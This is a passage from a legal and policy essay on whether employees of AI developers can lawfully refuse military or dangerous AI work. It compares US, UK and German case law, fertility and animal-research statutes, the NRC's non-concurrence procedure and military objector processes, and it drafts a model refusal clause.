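She would have a much better case if her objection were religious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate religious belief and practice unless this would cause undue hardship. For decades, many courts let employers deny accommodation if the burden was more than trivial. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must show that the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business. Inconvenience to colleagues matters only if it affects the business, and their dislike of religion or of accommodation doesn't count.

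A Quaker researcher who asked to stay off one military contract would probably keep her job, because a company with thousands of staff and many projects would struggle to show that moving her was a substantial burden. But it could choose any reasonable accommodation, which might be a transfer she doesn't want. The company would have a stronger defence if nearly all its work served the military, or if she objected to improving its main model at all.

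A secular researcher might also qualify. Federal regulations count moral or ethical beliefs as religious if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious views, a standard taken from the draft-era rulings in *Seeger* and *Welsh*. Lifelong pacifism could meet this standard, but an objection to one president's foreign policy probably could not, because courts tend to treat such views as political.

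The Supreme Court case closest to hers is *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that rolled sheet steel. His employer closed the foundry and transferred him to a department that made turrets for tanks. All the other departments open to him also made weapons, so he asked the company to lay him off. It refused, and he quit. Indiana then denied him unemployment benefits because it found that he had left for personal reasons.

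By eight votes to one, the Court held that the state had violated Thomas's freedom of religion. A fellow Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work, and Thomas was willing to make steel that might later go into weapons. The justices said judges should not decide whether he had drawn this line in the right place. This helps anyone working on general-purpose technology, because an objector may accept remote involvement and refuse closer involvement without showing that the distinction is perfectly logical.

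But Thomas won only unemployment benefits. He did not get his job back, and the Court did not say that his employer should have found him other work. The constitutional right he relied on binds governments, not private companies, and the Court limited it to beliefs rooted in religion.

In March 2026 Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, relied partly on *Thomas* to argue that Anthropic had its own religious-liberty claim against the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive had said that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. In 2014 the Supreme Court let Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, use the Religious Freedom Restoration Act to avoid paying for insurance that covered certain contraceptives. May thinks the same statute could protect an AI company that refuses to help build weapons. It is doubtful that Anthropic's convictions count as religious,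 and the company sued on other grounds. The statute restrains only the government, so if May is right, a company could have a legal right of conscience against its government customer that its own secular employees lack against the company.

### United States: group refusals and dangerous work

A refusal might be protected if employees make it together. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, including professionals but not supervisors, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them, although they had no union and had left without permission.

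The machinists were protesting about their own working conditions, whereas ten researchers who refuse to write targeting software are mainly protesting about what happens to other people. The Supreme Court said in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees may pursue their common interests outside their own workplace, but that they lose protection when the link to those interests is too weak. The researchers would have a better case if they also objected to something that affects them as workers, such as compulsory security vetting or a transfer they never agreed to.

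Even if the subject qualified, they might not be protected, because the labour board and the courts have generally refused to protect employees who stay at work on full pay and decline only some of their tasks. A complete walkout is usually safer in law than turning down one assignment, although the employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over ordinary demands. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 might therefore have had little protection if Google had fired them. Our researcher and her colleagues would most likely lose their jobs, or spend years finding out whether they had a legal right to keep them.

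US law gives employees a very narrow right to refuse physically dangerous tasks. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their employer sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects a worker who reasonably believes she faces death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has no time to get the danger removed through the usual legal channels.

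The regulation doesn't protect our researcher's job, because she is at her desk and the danger is to people far away. Someone who refuses to help train a model because it might escape human control could at least say that she would be among the victims. But she would still have to show that a reasonable person would see a real and urgent danger, which is hard when many of her colleagues disagree.

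### United Kingdom: philosophical belief

The Equality Act 2010 protects employees from discrimination over "any religious or philosophical belief" from their first day at work. *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) concerned a manager's belief in a moral duty to act on climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a philosophical belief must be genuine, concern a weighty aspect of human life, and be cogent, serious and worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available.

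A general pacifist should pass. A researcher who thinks that today's models are too unreliable to suggest targets might fail the last requirement, since she could change her mind when the error rate falls. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate asked to be excused from cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples, saying there wasn't enough evidence that this was good for the children. The appeal tribunal held that this was an opinion about evidence, not a protected belief. Objections to dangerous AI development are especially vulnerable to this reasoning because they usually depend on a technical forecast. A researcher would have a stronger claim if she relied on an underlying principle, such as the belief that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent.

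Even if her belief is protected, she might not have the right to refuse the work. Her employer would say that it dismissed her for refusing and would have dismissed anyone else who did. She would then have to argue indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule requiring everyone to do their assigned work puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer could still win by showing that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Unlike Title VII, British law has no separate duty to accommodate belief.

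Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, lost on this point. She refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples, and her council disciplined her even though it could have asked other registrars to do them. The Court of Appeal sided with the council in 2009, as did the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. The council's aim of treating all couples equally carried great weight. An AI company that wanted targeting software would have to rely on cost and staffing, which is a weaker defence if many of its employees are willing to write the software. Our researcher therefore has a real chance of winning, but she could still lose.

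If she wins, she will probably get compensation rather than her job back, because tribunals can order reinstatement for unfair dismissal but rarely do. An ordinary unfair-dismissal claim requires two years' service, which is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

British law protects refusals over physical danger more broadly than American law does. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from danger that they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he considered unfit to eat, and the appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. An engineer could try this argument if she refused to release a model that she had just seen help a tester make a weapon. The danger would be much harder to call imminent if she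 refused to train a model that nobody would use for a year.

### Germany: the 1989 ruling on research doctors

The closest precedent is a judgment by Germany's Federal Labour Court on 24 May 1989. A pharmaceutical company was developing a drug to suppress vomiting, which could help cancer patients. The company noted in an internal paper that the market would grow considerably if the drug could also treat radiation sickness in a nuclear war. Two doctors in the research department refused to work on it because they thought it could make nuclear war easier to fight, and the company dismissed them. A lower court ruled for the company, but the Federal Labour Court overturned that decision and sent the case back for further findings.

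AI researchers are in a similar position. The doctors objected to a military use of a product that also had a plainly good civilian use, the use was only a possibility, and their job was to do the research rather than to decide who bought the result. The court's test has five parts:

1. The employee must describe a concrete and serious conflict between the assigned work and her conscience. A decision of conscience is a serious moral decision, in terms of good and evil, that she feels absolutely bound to follow.
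2. The court checks that the conflict is real, but it doesn't judge whether her conscience is right.
3. The employer must weigh the conflict against its own interests. The 1989 judgment asked whether she should have expected the conflict when she took the job, whether the business needed this particular employee to do the work, and whether many more such conflicts were likely.
4. If the balance favours her, the instruction doesn't bind her, and refusing it is not a breach of contract.
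5. The employer may still dismiss her, without blaming her, if it has no other suitable work that avoids the conflict.

The court applied and refined this approach in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), a judgment about a Muslim shop assistant who refused to stack shelves with alcoholic drinks. He had stacked them before, but this didn't defeat his claim, as he explained that his convictions had since become stricter. The court also held that his belief didn't have to match prevailing Islamic teaching, because the constitution protects whatever a person sincerely feels bound by.

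The judges also gave less weight to whether an employee could have foreseen the conflict. Foreseeing that one might arise doesn't defeat a claim, but an employee who knew when she signed her contract that she could never do the promised work will normally lose. If the conflict was foreseeable, the employer need only try obvious alternatives that cause it no great difficulty. The employee must outline what other work she could do, and the employer must prove that none is available. As in 1989, the court sent the case back to establish whether such work was available. Both judgments made dismissal harder without guaranteeing that an objector would keep her job.

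In *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (ArbG München, May 2026), an employee passed the first parts of the test and still lost. He was a tram driver, recognised by the state as a conscientious objector in 1993, who refused to drive a tram painted in camouflage to advertise careers in the German army. The Munich court accepted that his conflict of conscience was real. But it thought driving the tram was only at the edge of what freedom of conscience protects, far from having to shoot people, and he had been assigned to it only once in 21 months.

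Excusing one driver would have been easy, but the court reasoned that the company would then have to treat all of its roughly 5,000 employees equally, and others might refuse vehicles because of the advertisements on them. Two other drivers had already objected to the same tram. The driver must therefore operate the tram, although an appeal is pending.

Our researcher has a stronger case than the driver because her work would help choose targets and would fill her days for months. A large developer could probably move her to another project, and if it can, she keeps her job. German dismissal law generally protects her only if she has more than six months' service and works in an establishment with more than ten employees. If she had knowingly joined a defence team, she would probably lose.

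The Munich court's reasoning about equal treatment is worrying for AI staff because it weakens a conscience claim as more colleagues share it. Hundreds of researchers have signed letters against military contracts, so an employer could argue that excusing one of them would mean excusing them all. The law would then protect a lone objector, whom the company can easily replace, better than a large group that could affect the project.

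German law protects people who object to AI development itself better than American or British law does. Pierce and McClintock both lost partly because judges saw their objections as disagreements about evidence. A German court would ask whether the researcher sincerely felt bound not to help train the model, without deciding whether her forecast was correct. But if the company mainly trains that model, it could have little other work to give her, and could then dismiss her.

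### Statutes that let scientists refuse

Some legislatures have given scientific staff a statutory right to refuse. Under section 38 of the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody with a conscientious objection to taking part in an activity governed by the Act has any duty, "however arising", to do so. This covers research on human embryos as well as fertility treatment. The words "however arising" include duties under an employment contract, so a laboratory can't rely on the job description to compel someone to take part. The objection need not be religious, but the objector has to prove it.

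Section 38 doesn't mention reassignment, pay or promotion, and it sets no penalty for an employer who treats someone worse for refusing. A researcher dismissed for refusing embryo work would have a strong argument, but she would have to make it under ordinary employment law.

Italy's Law 413 of 1993 goes much further, letting doctors, researchers, technicians, nurses and university students refuse to take part directly in work specifically and necessarily aimed at animal experiments. Nobody may suffer for refusing. Objecting employees have a right to other duties at the same grade and pay, within existing staffing levels. Institutions that experiment on animals must tell workers and students about the right. Job applicants declare their objection when they apply, which helps the employer plan but also lets it see who may refuse work before it decides whom to hire.

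If either country had passed such a law for military AI, our researcher would have no duty to do the work, and under the Italian model she would clearly keep her job. But both statutes cover activities that are easy to recognise. Laboratory staff can tell when they are using an embryo or a mouse, but an AI developer may not know whether an improvement to a general-purpose model will end up in a weapon.

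### The 2026 claims against using AI

In 2026 some employees began to ask for religious exemptions from using AI tools at work. In June, *AI adoption meets its first conscientious objector* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2026) described a software engineer who had reportedly obtained one. A month earlier, *Can workers refuse to use AI on religious grounds?* (O'Halloran, 2026) reported that Australian employers were increasingly hearing moral objections to AI. O'Halloran, an employment lawyer, thought an employee who could cite formal religious teaching, such as the Vatican's statements on AI and human dignity, would be in a much stronger position than one with only a personal conviction. No Australian court had yet decided such a case.

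The American precedent that O'Halloran cites concerns an evangelical Christian coal worker whose employer insisted that he clock in with a hand scanner. He believed that the scan would give him the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. A federal jury awarded him $150,000 in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. The company had already let two employees with injured hands type a number into a keypad instead, so accommodating him would have cost it practically nothing.

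Someone who refuses to use an AI tool can often do the same job another way. A miner who types a number into a keypad can still mine coal, and a programmer without an AI assistant can still write code, though perhaps more slowly. Someone who refuses to build AI is declining to produce what the employer sells, so the employer needs either another person to do the work or a different product. O'Halloran similarly argues that employers can more easily defend refusing to accommodate objections to AI tools when AI is central to the role. A researcher at a frontier developer who wants nothing to do with AI therefore has almost no claim to accommodation, while one who objects to a single military contract has a much better one. Exemptions for users may also become harder to get as more jobs come to depend on AI.

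### Gaps that a written right would have to fill

| Existing protection | Does the researcher keep her job? | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US public-policy exception | No, because the contract is lawful | Protection for ethical objections to lawful work |
| Title VII | Probably, if her objection is religious and the company can move her | Protection for secular objections that lack the strength of a religious belief |
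| US unemployment benefit after *Thomas* | No; she may get benefit if she leaves for religious reasons | A duty on the employer to offer other work |
| US law on group action | Probably not | Protection for people who decline one task and keep doing the rest |
| US right to refuse dangerous work | No, because the danger is to others | Protection for objections based on harm to the public or long-term risk |
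| UK Equality Act | Uncertain; if she wins, she probably gets money instead | A duty to reassign, and protection for objections based on a technical forecast |
| German conscience test | Probably, if other suitable work exists | A guarantee of other work, and protection that doesn't weaken when many people object |
| UK section 38 and Italy's Law 413 | Neither applies to AI | An equivalent for AI, with a workable definition of the work it covers |

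## Deciding which work may be refused

A written right to refuse has to define which work it covers. Courts have faced similar choices about conscripts who objected to one war but not to others, and about midwives who didn't want to supervise abortions. Both precedents help in drafting a right for AI staff, although neither involves a single product shared by all customers.

### Objecting to one war but not to others

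During the Vietnam War, US draft law exempted anyone who "by reason of religious training and belief" was opposed to "participation in war in any form". The Supreme Court read the first phrase broadly in *Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh* (1970), extending the exemption to people without conventional religious faith. May notes that Welsh had crossed the word "religion" off his draft form. The employment-law test for moral beliefs comes from these two cases.

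In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court read the second phrase strictly and ruled against two men who objected only to the Vietnam War. Gillette would have fought to defend the country or to keep the peace for the United Nations. Negre, a devout Catholic already in the army, believed that his faith required him to tell just wars from unjust ones. Nobody doubted their sincerity, but both were selective objectors, who refused some wars and accepted others. Later that year, *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, the Court's decision in Muhammad Ali's appeal, summarised the resulting test, which required an objector to oppose all war, to do so on grounds that counted as religious, and to be sincere.

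Almost every objector at an AI company is selective. Alex Turner wanted binding limits on what the Pentagon could do with Gemini. May describes Anthropic itself as a selective objector because it might accept autonomous weapons once they are reliable enough. A right modelled on the draft law would protect hardly anyone except a few pacifists, so it matters whether the Court's reasons apply to a company.

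The justices worried most about fairness. When the state decides who goes to war, each exemption sends someone else, and the justices feared bitterness if the choice looked arbitrary. This concern is much weaker at a company, where the colleague who takes over the work is in no danger and may even want it. However, an employee needs the exemption less than Gillette did, because she can resign, while he faced a criminal conviction.

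The Court also thought that selective objections were too varied to judge consistently. People might object to a war's purpose, its legality, the weapons used or the choice of enemy, and it was hard to tell conscience from ordinary political disagreement. The two men hadn't explained why objecting to one conflict should excuse them from all military service, including tasks barely connected with it. Objections to AI projects vary just as much, but a company can excuse someone from one project and keep her working on everything else, so a mistaken exemption does far less harm.

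Selective objections can also lapse when the facts change. An engineer who objects because a model misidentifies people may not object to the next version. A company can ask her again when the model or the contract changes.

The Court feared that of two people with the same complaint, the one who was "more articulate, better educated, or better counseled" would win. That concern applies fully to AI companies. A senior researcher will probably argue her case better than a junior support engineer, and her manager has more reason to please her. Listing some kinds of work that anyone may decline without having to justify it would reduce this advantage.

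The government also argued that selective objection undermines democratic decisions. The Court called this interest "highly problematical" because it would justify refusing every exemption, and did not rely on it. The argument would be even weaker coming from a company, whose decision to bid for a contract isn't democratic.

*Gillette* is therefore a poor reason to exclude selective objectors from a company policy. The Court said that Congress could reasonably have exempted them. It also mentioned a practical argument for exemptions, that the army can't turn a sincere objector into an effective soldier. A company should be similarly reluctant to rely on targeting software written by someone who thinks it is immoral.

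### How close the employee must be to the act

The second precedent concerns how directly someone must be involved in the work to refuse it. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 gives people with a conscientious objection the right not to "participate in" treatment that ends a pregnancy, except where it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow co-ordinated a labour ward where a few abortions took place. They did not want to assign, supervise or support the midwives who cared for those patients. A Scottish appeal court agreed that the right covered any involvement in the treatment.

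The UK Supreme Court's *Greater Glasgow Health Board (Appellant) v Doogan and another (Respondents) (Scotland)* (2014) unanimously reversed that decision. The judges held that participating means taking part "in a hands-on capacity". The co-ordinators could refuse to give pain relief during an abortion, to stand in for the midwife during her break, or to advise her about that patient. They still had to book the patient in, allocate staff and keep a general eye on the ward. If a patient or midwife asked for help, a co-ordinator had to find someone else who would give it.

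The judges were interpreting one statute and did not decide whether the hospital should have adjusted the midwives' jobs under other laws. They thought Parliament in 1967 probably had the treatment in mind rather than the many administrative tasks around it. *Conscientious Objection in Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and Others*, a legal commentary, defends the narrow reading and traces it to *Janaway*, an earlier case about a doctor's secretary who refused to type a letter referring a patient for an abortion.

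If an AI company adopted the same rule, an engineer could refuse to connect a model to a military database because she would be doing the work itself, but her director could not refuse to choose the engineers for the project.

The line is harder to apply to the people who build the model. Hospital staff can identify the patient who is having an abortion. At a frontier developer, one general-purpose model may serve a bank, a school and an air force, and nearly all technical staff contribute to every use of it. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that things the researcher had "pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. Counting that kind of contribution would let most of the technical staff refuse most of their work, while counting only hands-on work would limit the right to a small team that adapts the model for the military.

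How directly an employee works on a military use is a poor measure of their effect on it. A researcher who makes the general model much better at reading aerial images may do more for the accuracy of air strikes than the engineer who installs it for the military. The best argument for limiting the right to direct work is practical. A company can excuse the engineer and carry on with its other work, but it can't excuse everyone who improves the model.

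### Four ways to define the work

The simplest scope is a list of named projects, such as a particular Pentagon contract. Staff and managers can easily tell what the list covers. But the company controls it, refusing work on a new project is unprotected until someone adds that project, and a secret project may never be listed.

A list of uses that employees may refuse to work on, such as weapons and mass surveillance, covers projects that don't exist yet. It works well if the customer has said how it will use the system. But if the contract allows any lawful use, the employee can't show that her work falls on the list. A drafter can fix this by treating a contract as covering every listed use that it doesn't effectively prohibit.

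The third option lets an employee object to any project but refuse only direct contributions to it, meaning work done specifically for that project rather than general work it also uses. As a practical test, she may refuse a task if the company would not have given it to her without the project. For example, she may refuse to train the model on intelligence reports, but not to improve its general reasoning. Eddie Thomas drew much the same line when he was willing to make steel but not tank turrets.

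Some tasks will be disputed. Google's air gap would have been useful to financial firms as well as the Pentagon, so a manager could have said that the company needed it anyway. The test should depend on why the company wants the task done now, and a manager who cites another reason should have to show that it applies.

All three scopes work better for objections to a model's use than to its development. A drafter could call the next general-purpose model a "project", but almost everyone in research would be contributing to it directly. The fourth scope avoids this problem by letting an employee refuse to approve a safety-critical step, such as a test result or a release, while the rest of the work continues.

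### Non-concurrence at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has used a procedure of this kind across the agency since 2006. Before it issues a formal document, the staff responsible record that they agree with it, or "concur". An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document can refuse to concur. The NRC (2020) sets out the procedure in a management directive:

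1. She discusses the problem with her supervisor. If that fails, she files a form with her reasons and the alternatives she proposes.
2. Her supervisor adds comments, and a co-ordinator reviews the objection with the people involved.
3. A senior manager, one level above the person who will sign the document, approves the agency's written answer.
4. The form goes with the document to whoever signs it. The agency normally can't issue the document until these steps are complete.

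Managers must not blame a reviewer for the delay her objection causes, or take her off the list of reviewers to stop her from objecting. An AI company would need the second rule too, because otherwise it could get around an evaluator who refuses to approve a test by asking someone else to approve it.

An employee may decline to say that she agrees with a document, but she has no right to refuse work. She must still do the tasks assigned to her in preparing the document, and management can overrule her. The procedure requires managers to answer her objection and ensures that the person who decides sees it.

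In a 2025 case, NRC managers drafted a favourable reply to GE-Hitachi, a reactor maker that had asked how to interpret a safety rule for its new BWRX-300 design. Two senior engineers and a branch chief refused to concur. In the NRC's published file on the dispute, *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), they argued that the letter relaxed a requirement the agency had applied for about 50 years, and that so large a change needed a formal rulemaking. A senior manager consulted an independent technical expert within the agency, replied to each point, and concluded after almost three months that the letter needed no change. The objectors still disagreed, but their reasons are public, apart from many passages the NRC blacked out.

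Most objections seem to leave the original decision in place. Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post sympathetic to the procedure, acknowledges this but notes that objections have sometimes changed the decision. Some objections reach the NRC's commissioners. When staff proposed an overhaul of reactor inspections, the paper they sent the commissioners included a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen out minor findings. The commissioners adopted the overhaul, including a change to how the agency evaluates such findings, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates*.

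Few people use the procedure. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found only 20 forms from the previous three years, although the agency's records were so poor that there may have been others. The auditors judged the procedure valuable and generally working as intended. But of the 43 filers and managers they interviewed, 70% misunderstood their own rights or duties, and some filers didn't know they could ask to have their names removed from a document.

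Evidence conflicts on whether objectors suffer for objecting. The auditors found that three objectors got lower performance ratings afterwards, but nothing in the appraisals linked this to the objection. In a 2013 NRC survey, 75% of respondents who had used the procedure reported poor reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. Nuke Power Talk points out that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are more likely to answer.

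*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reported that only 68% of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum was a critic of the agency, but the figure comes from a survey that nearly 80% of staff typically answer. It measures fear rather than actual retaliation, and an internal study put possible reports of reprisal at about five in three years. The NRC later told Congress that this study was not a consensus product, though it acted on seven of its nine recommendations. Still, a procedure that a third of staff may be afraid to use will miss some objections.

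The other complaint has been that the process is slow. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that a non-concurrence has historically taken 59 working days. The agency now aims for 11 to 15, depending on how much the issue matters for safety, and two trials averaged 7.5. The new targets match the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's (2025) recommendation that the effort put into each objection depend on its importance for safety. Staff use this procedure, and a related one for objecting to decisions already made, about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions.

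The new timetable would suit an AI developer surprisingly well. Suppose a manager wants to end a safety test two weeks early, and the evaluator refuses to approve it. If the launch has to wait the two or three weeks it takes to answer her, cutting the test short saves no time, so the manager might as well let it finish. Without a rule that the launch must wait, the company could release the model before answering her.

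An AI company might still handle objections worse than the NRC does. The NRC has no product to launch, and as a public agency it publishes some of its files. Managers at a developer would judge objections that could cost their company revenue. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should therefore answer the objection, and the objection should reach the board if the company goes ahead with the launch.

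### Five cases

| Employee | Named projects | Listed uses | Direct contribution | Refusal to sign off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer on a classified deployment | Covered if the company has listed it | Covered if she can learn the use and it is listed | Covered | Not covered, unless she approves a safety step |
| Researcher improving the general model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
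| Engineer told to loosen safety filters for a government | Covered if the contract is listed | Covered if she can learn the use and it is listed | Covered | May withhold approval, but must still write the change |
| Evaluator told to approve a shortened test | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Employee who objects to safety research | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the research is a separate project | Not covered |

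The engineer on the classified deployment has the easiest case. Her work exists only because of the contract, so she may refuse it as a direct contribution even if the company left the project off its list.

Google agreed to change its safety filters, which block harmful requests, if the government asks. An engineer told to loosen them contributes directly, because she is changing the product for one customer. A right to withhold approval would help her less than a right to refuse the work. Her objection would reach whoever decides whether to release the code, but she would still have to write it.

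The evaluator may be happy to work on the model but think it needs two more weeks of testing. She has no customer or use to object to, so she needs the fourth scope. That scope also has the most obvious link to safety, because by objecting she warns someone who can still act on the danger.

Objections to safety research are an awkward case. Some people argue that this work speeds up development by making models more useful and easier to sell. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn them into popular products. Suppose an employee refuses to work on a method for detecting deception because she expects it to help her company release stronger models sooner. The direct contribution criterion covers her, since the method is a separate project. A company that wants only safety gains might exclude such objections, but it would then protect only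 employees whose moral views it shares. The company would probably lose little by excusing her, as she would be unlikely to do the research well.

None of the four scopes covers the researcher who improves the general model. She may have the strongest moral complaint of the five if her work makes every military use more effective. But protecting her would mean protecting almost any researcher who objected to almost any customer.

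Combining direct contribution with refusal to sign off covers the other four. A list of uses is worth adding, so that people who object to weapons work don't have to argue that their objection is serious. Named projects can serve as examples.

### The right to know

The AI Now Institute asked for a right to know alongside the right to refuse. If employees had only the right to refuse, Google could have avoided objections to its Pentagon contract by not telling them about it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May 2026 that many colleagues were still unaware of the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. An internal memo on military partnerships did not explicitly mention the deal.

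Google could have told its staff more in this case. For other work, secrecy law limits what a company can tell employees. The company may be free to disclose that a contract exists but not what it is for, and even employees with security clearance usually learn only what their own task requires.

When work is classified, a company can tell an employee so, say that it can't explain the purpose, and let her refuse for that reason alone. Some employees would then turn down harmless projects. To make this less common, the company could appoint a reviewer with security clearance, independent of the project, to read the contract and tell her only whether it allows any of the listed uses. She would have to trust the reviewer, and the government would have to agree to the arrangement.

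When a model runs on an isolated military network, the company may not know how it is used either. The company can then tell employees only which uses the contract permits. This is a good reason to base the right to refuse on permitted uses rather than known ones.

An employee also needs to be able to object after she has started. Negre went through infantry training before making up his mind about Vietnam, because he wanted to hear the army's explanation first. An engineer may likewise learn or properly understand the purpose of her work only after several weeks.

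### A model clause

A company or union could start from this wording:

1. An employee may decline work assigned specifically for a project, customer or use that she believes is seriously wrong. She need not object to all work of that kind, and she may object after starting.
2. Work on weapons or mass surveillance counts as seriously wrong without further argument. A contract that does not effectively prohibit these uses counts as including them.
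3. An employee whose approval is required for a safety test, a safeguard or a release may withhold it and give written reasons. The step may not go ahead until a senior person who is not responsible for the launch has answered them in writing. The company may not replace her to avoid the objection.
4. Before assigning work under paragraph 1, the company must tell the employee who the customer is and which uses the contract permits. If the law prevents this, the company must say so, and she may decline for that reason.
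5. Paragraph 1 does not cover general improvements to a model that many customers use, or the allocation of staff. Nobody may decline work needed to stop immediate and serious harm to people.

The last sentence follows the emergency exception in the Abortion Act. It would apply, for example, to an engineer who objects to a military contract but is the only person available to shut down a dangerously malfunctioning system.

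Paragraph 3 lets a company overrule the evaluator once it has answered her. A stronger version would give her a veto, but then one mistaken or overcautious person could stop a release, and companies would be careful about whom they appointed. Like the NRC's procedure, the clause leaves out contractors, even though outside specialists test some frontier models.

The clause's largest omission is the researcher in paragraph 5. It gives her no right to stop improving the general model, even if she thinks the model is too dangerous to build or can't accept any military use of it. She can ask for a transfer, join a petition or resign. Deleting the exclusion would formally give her that right, but a company whose main business is the model could not honor it if many researchers used it.

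## Judging whether an objection is sincere

If employees may decline work they believe is seriously wrong, some could claim that belief without holding it, so a company has to decide whether to check. Armed forces have long experience of checking such claims, although the people making them usually want to avoid or leave military service, which is a much bigger request than a change of project.

### The US military procedure

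The United States has had no conscripts since 1973, but a volunteer can still come to believe that war is wrong. Instruction 1300.06, the Department of Defense's *Conscientious Objectors* (2017), lets such a person apply for discharge or for non-combatant duties. She must meet much the same test as a Vietnam-era draftee, so a selective objector doesn't qualify. Her claim goes through six steps:

1. She explains in writing what she believes, how she came to believe it and when it became incompatible with her duties. She also lists every school she has attended, every job she has held and her parents' religious denominations.
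2. A chaplain interviews her and gives a written opinion on how sincere and deep her conviction is. The conversation isn't confidential.
3. A mental-health professional reports whether she has a condition that the military should handle medically instead.
4. An investigating officer from outside her chain of command holds an informal hearing. She testifies under oath, and may call witnesses and bring a lawyer at her own expense. The officer then recommends a decision.
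5. She receives the whole file and may reply to it. Her commanders add their own recommendations.
6. A senior commander may approve the claim if he has been given that power. Otherwise the headquarters of her service decides, and it must give reasons for a refusal.

She has to prove her case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil lawsuits require. Reviewers consider both what she says and how she has lived. Galvin, who spent 26 years counselling objectors, asked how anyone can prove a belief. According to the instruction itself, no fixed objective standard can settle whether someone is sincere.

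While she waits, her commanders should make every effort to assign her duties that conflict as little as possible with her beliefs. She must still obey orders, including an order to transfer.

### How many apply and how many succeed

In *Military Personnel* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 425 applications for conscientious objector status in the US military between 2002 and 2006. The force numbered about 2.3 million. The services approved 53% of the applications and denied 44%. Processing took 221 days on average, with averages ranging from 160 days in the Navy to 357 in the Air Force Reserve. Most services could deploy applicants while they waited for a decision, though the Air Force and Marine Corps said they did not.

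The Navy approved 84% of its 31 applications and the Marine Corps 33% of its 43. These numbers are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Sailors who apply are unlikely to be so much more sincere than Marines who apply, so at least one service was probably making a lot of mistakes.

Approval rates also fell during the Gulf War. From 1988 to 1990 the military received up to 200 applications a year and approved 80% to 85% of them, according to an earlier GAO review. In 1991 it received 447 and approved about 61%. These figures don't show whether the war attracted weaker claims or made reviewers stricter.

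Applications later became rare. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reported that the Army had received a dozen or fewer a year since 2019. In 2024 the Army granted five and denied one.

Interest in conscientious objection rose sharply after the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps applicants, usually takes on about 50 clients a year but had more than 100 new ones between March and May (Mann-Shafir, 2026, *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*). Raw Story's *'They are scared'* (2026) put the total at about 140 by August. Calls to a military advice hotline have averaged about 320 a month since March, up from 150 (De La Garza, 2026, *Calls to military hotline hit record*). These figures come from groups that support objectors, and they count clients and calls rather than decided claims.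 Experts told NPR that people now trying to leave would not appear in hard data for months or years (*There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse*, 2026).

The rise in Germany is much larger. taz's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026) reports 16,869 applications from January to October 2026, against 3,879 in all of 2025 and 2,249 in 2024. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, but since January it has written to everyone who turns 18, and men must answer a questionnaire about serving. Many applicants are therefore probably young people who have never been in the army and want their objection on file.

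German officials decide claims of conscientious objection to military service from written applications, which must include a short letter, a CV and a detailed personal account of the applicant's reasons, according to *Steiler Anstieg bei Zahl der Kriegsdienstverweigerer* (Gepp, 2026). The agency handling the applications said it was returning a large number unprocessed because of their content, and that false instructions were circulating on social media.

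People have little reason to file an objection until they are close to facing the duty they object to. If 50 employees of an AI company object in the week it announces a military contract, the timing alone is therefore not evidence of opportunism.

### Captain Bledsoe's claim

Joy Bledsoe was an Army intelligence officer whose job could include preparing the files that commanders use to choose targets. An engineer who adapts a language model to suggest targets does similar work. Bledsoe's complaint, *Bledsoe v. Department of the Army* (2024), gives her account of what happened when she asked for non-combatant duties in November 2023.

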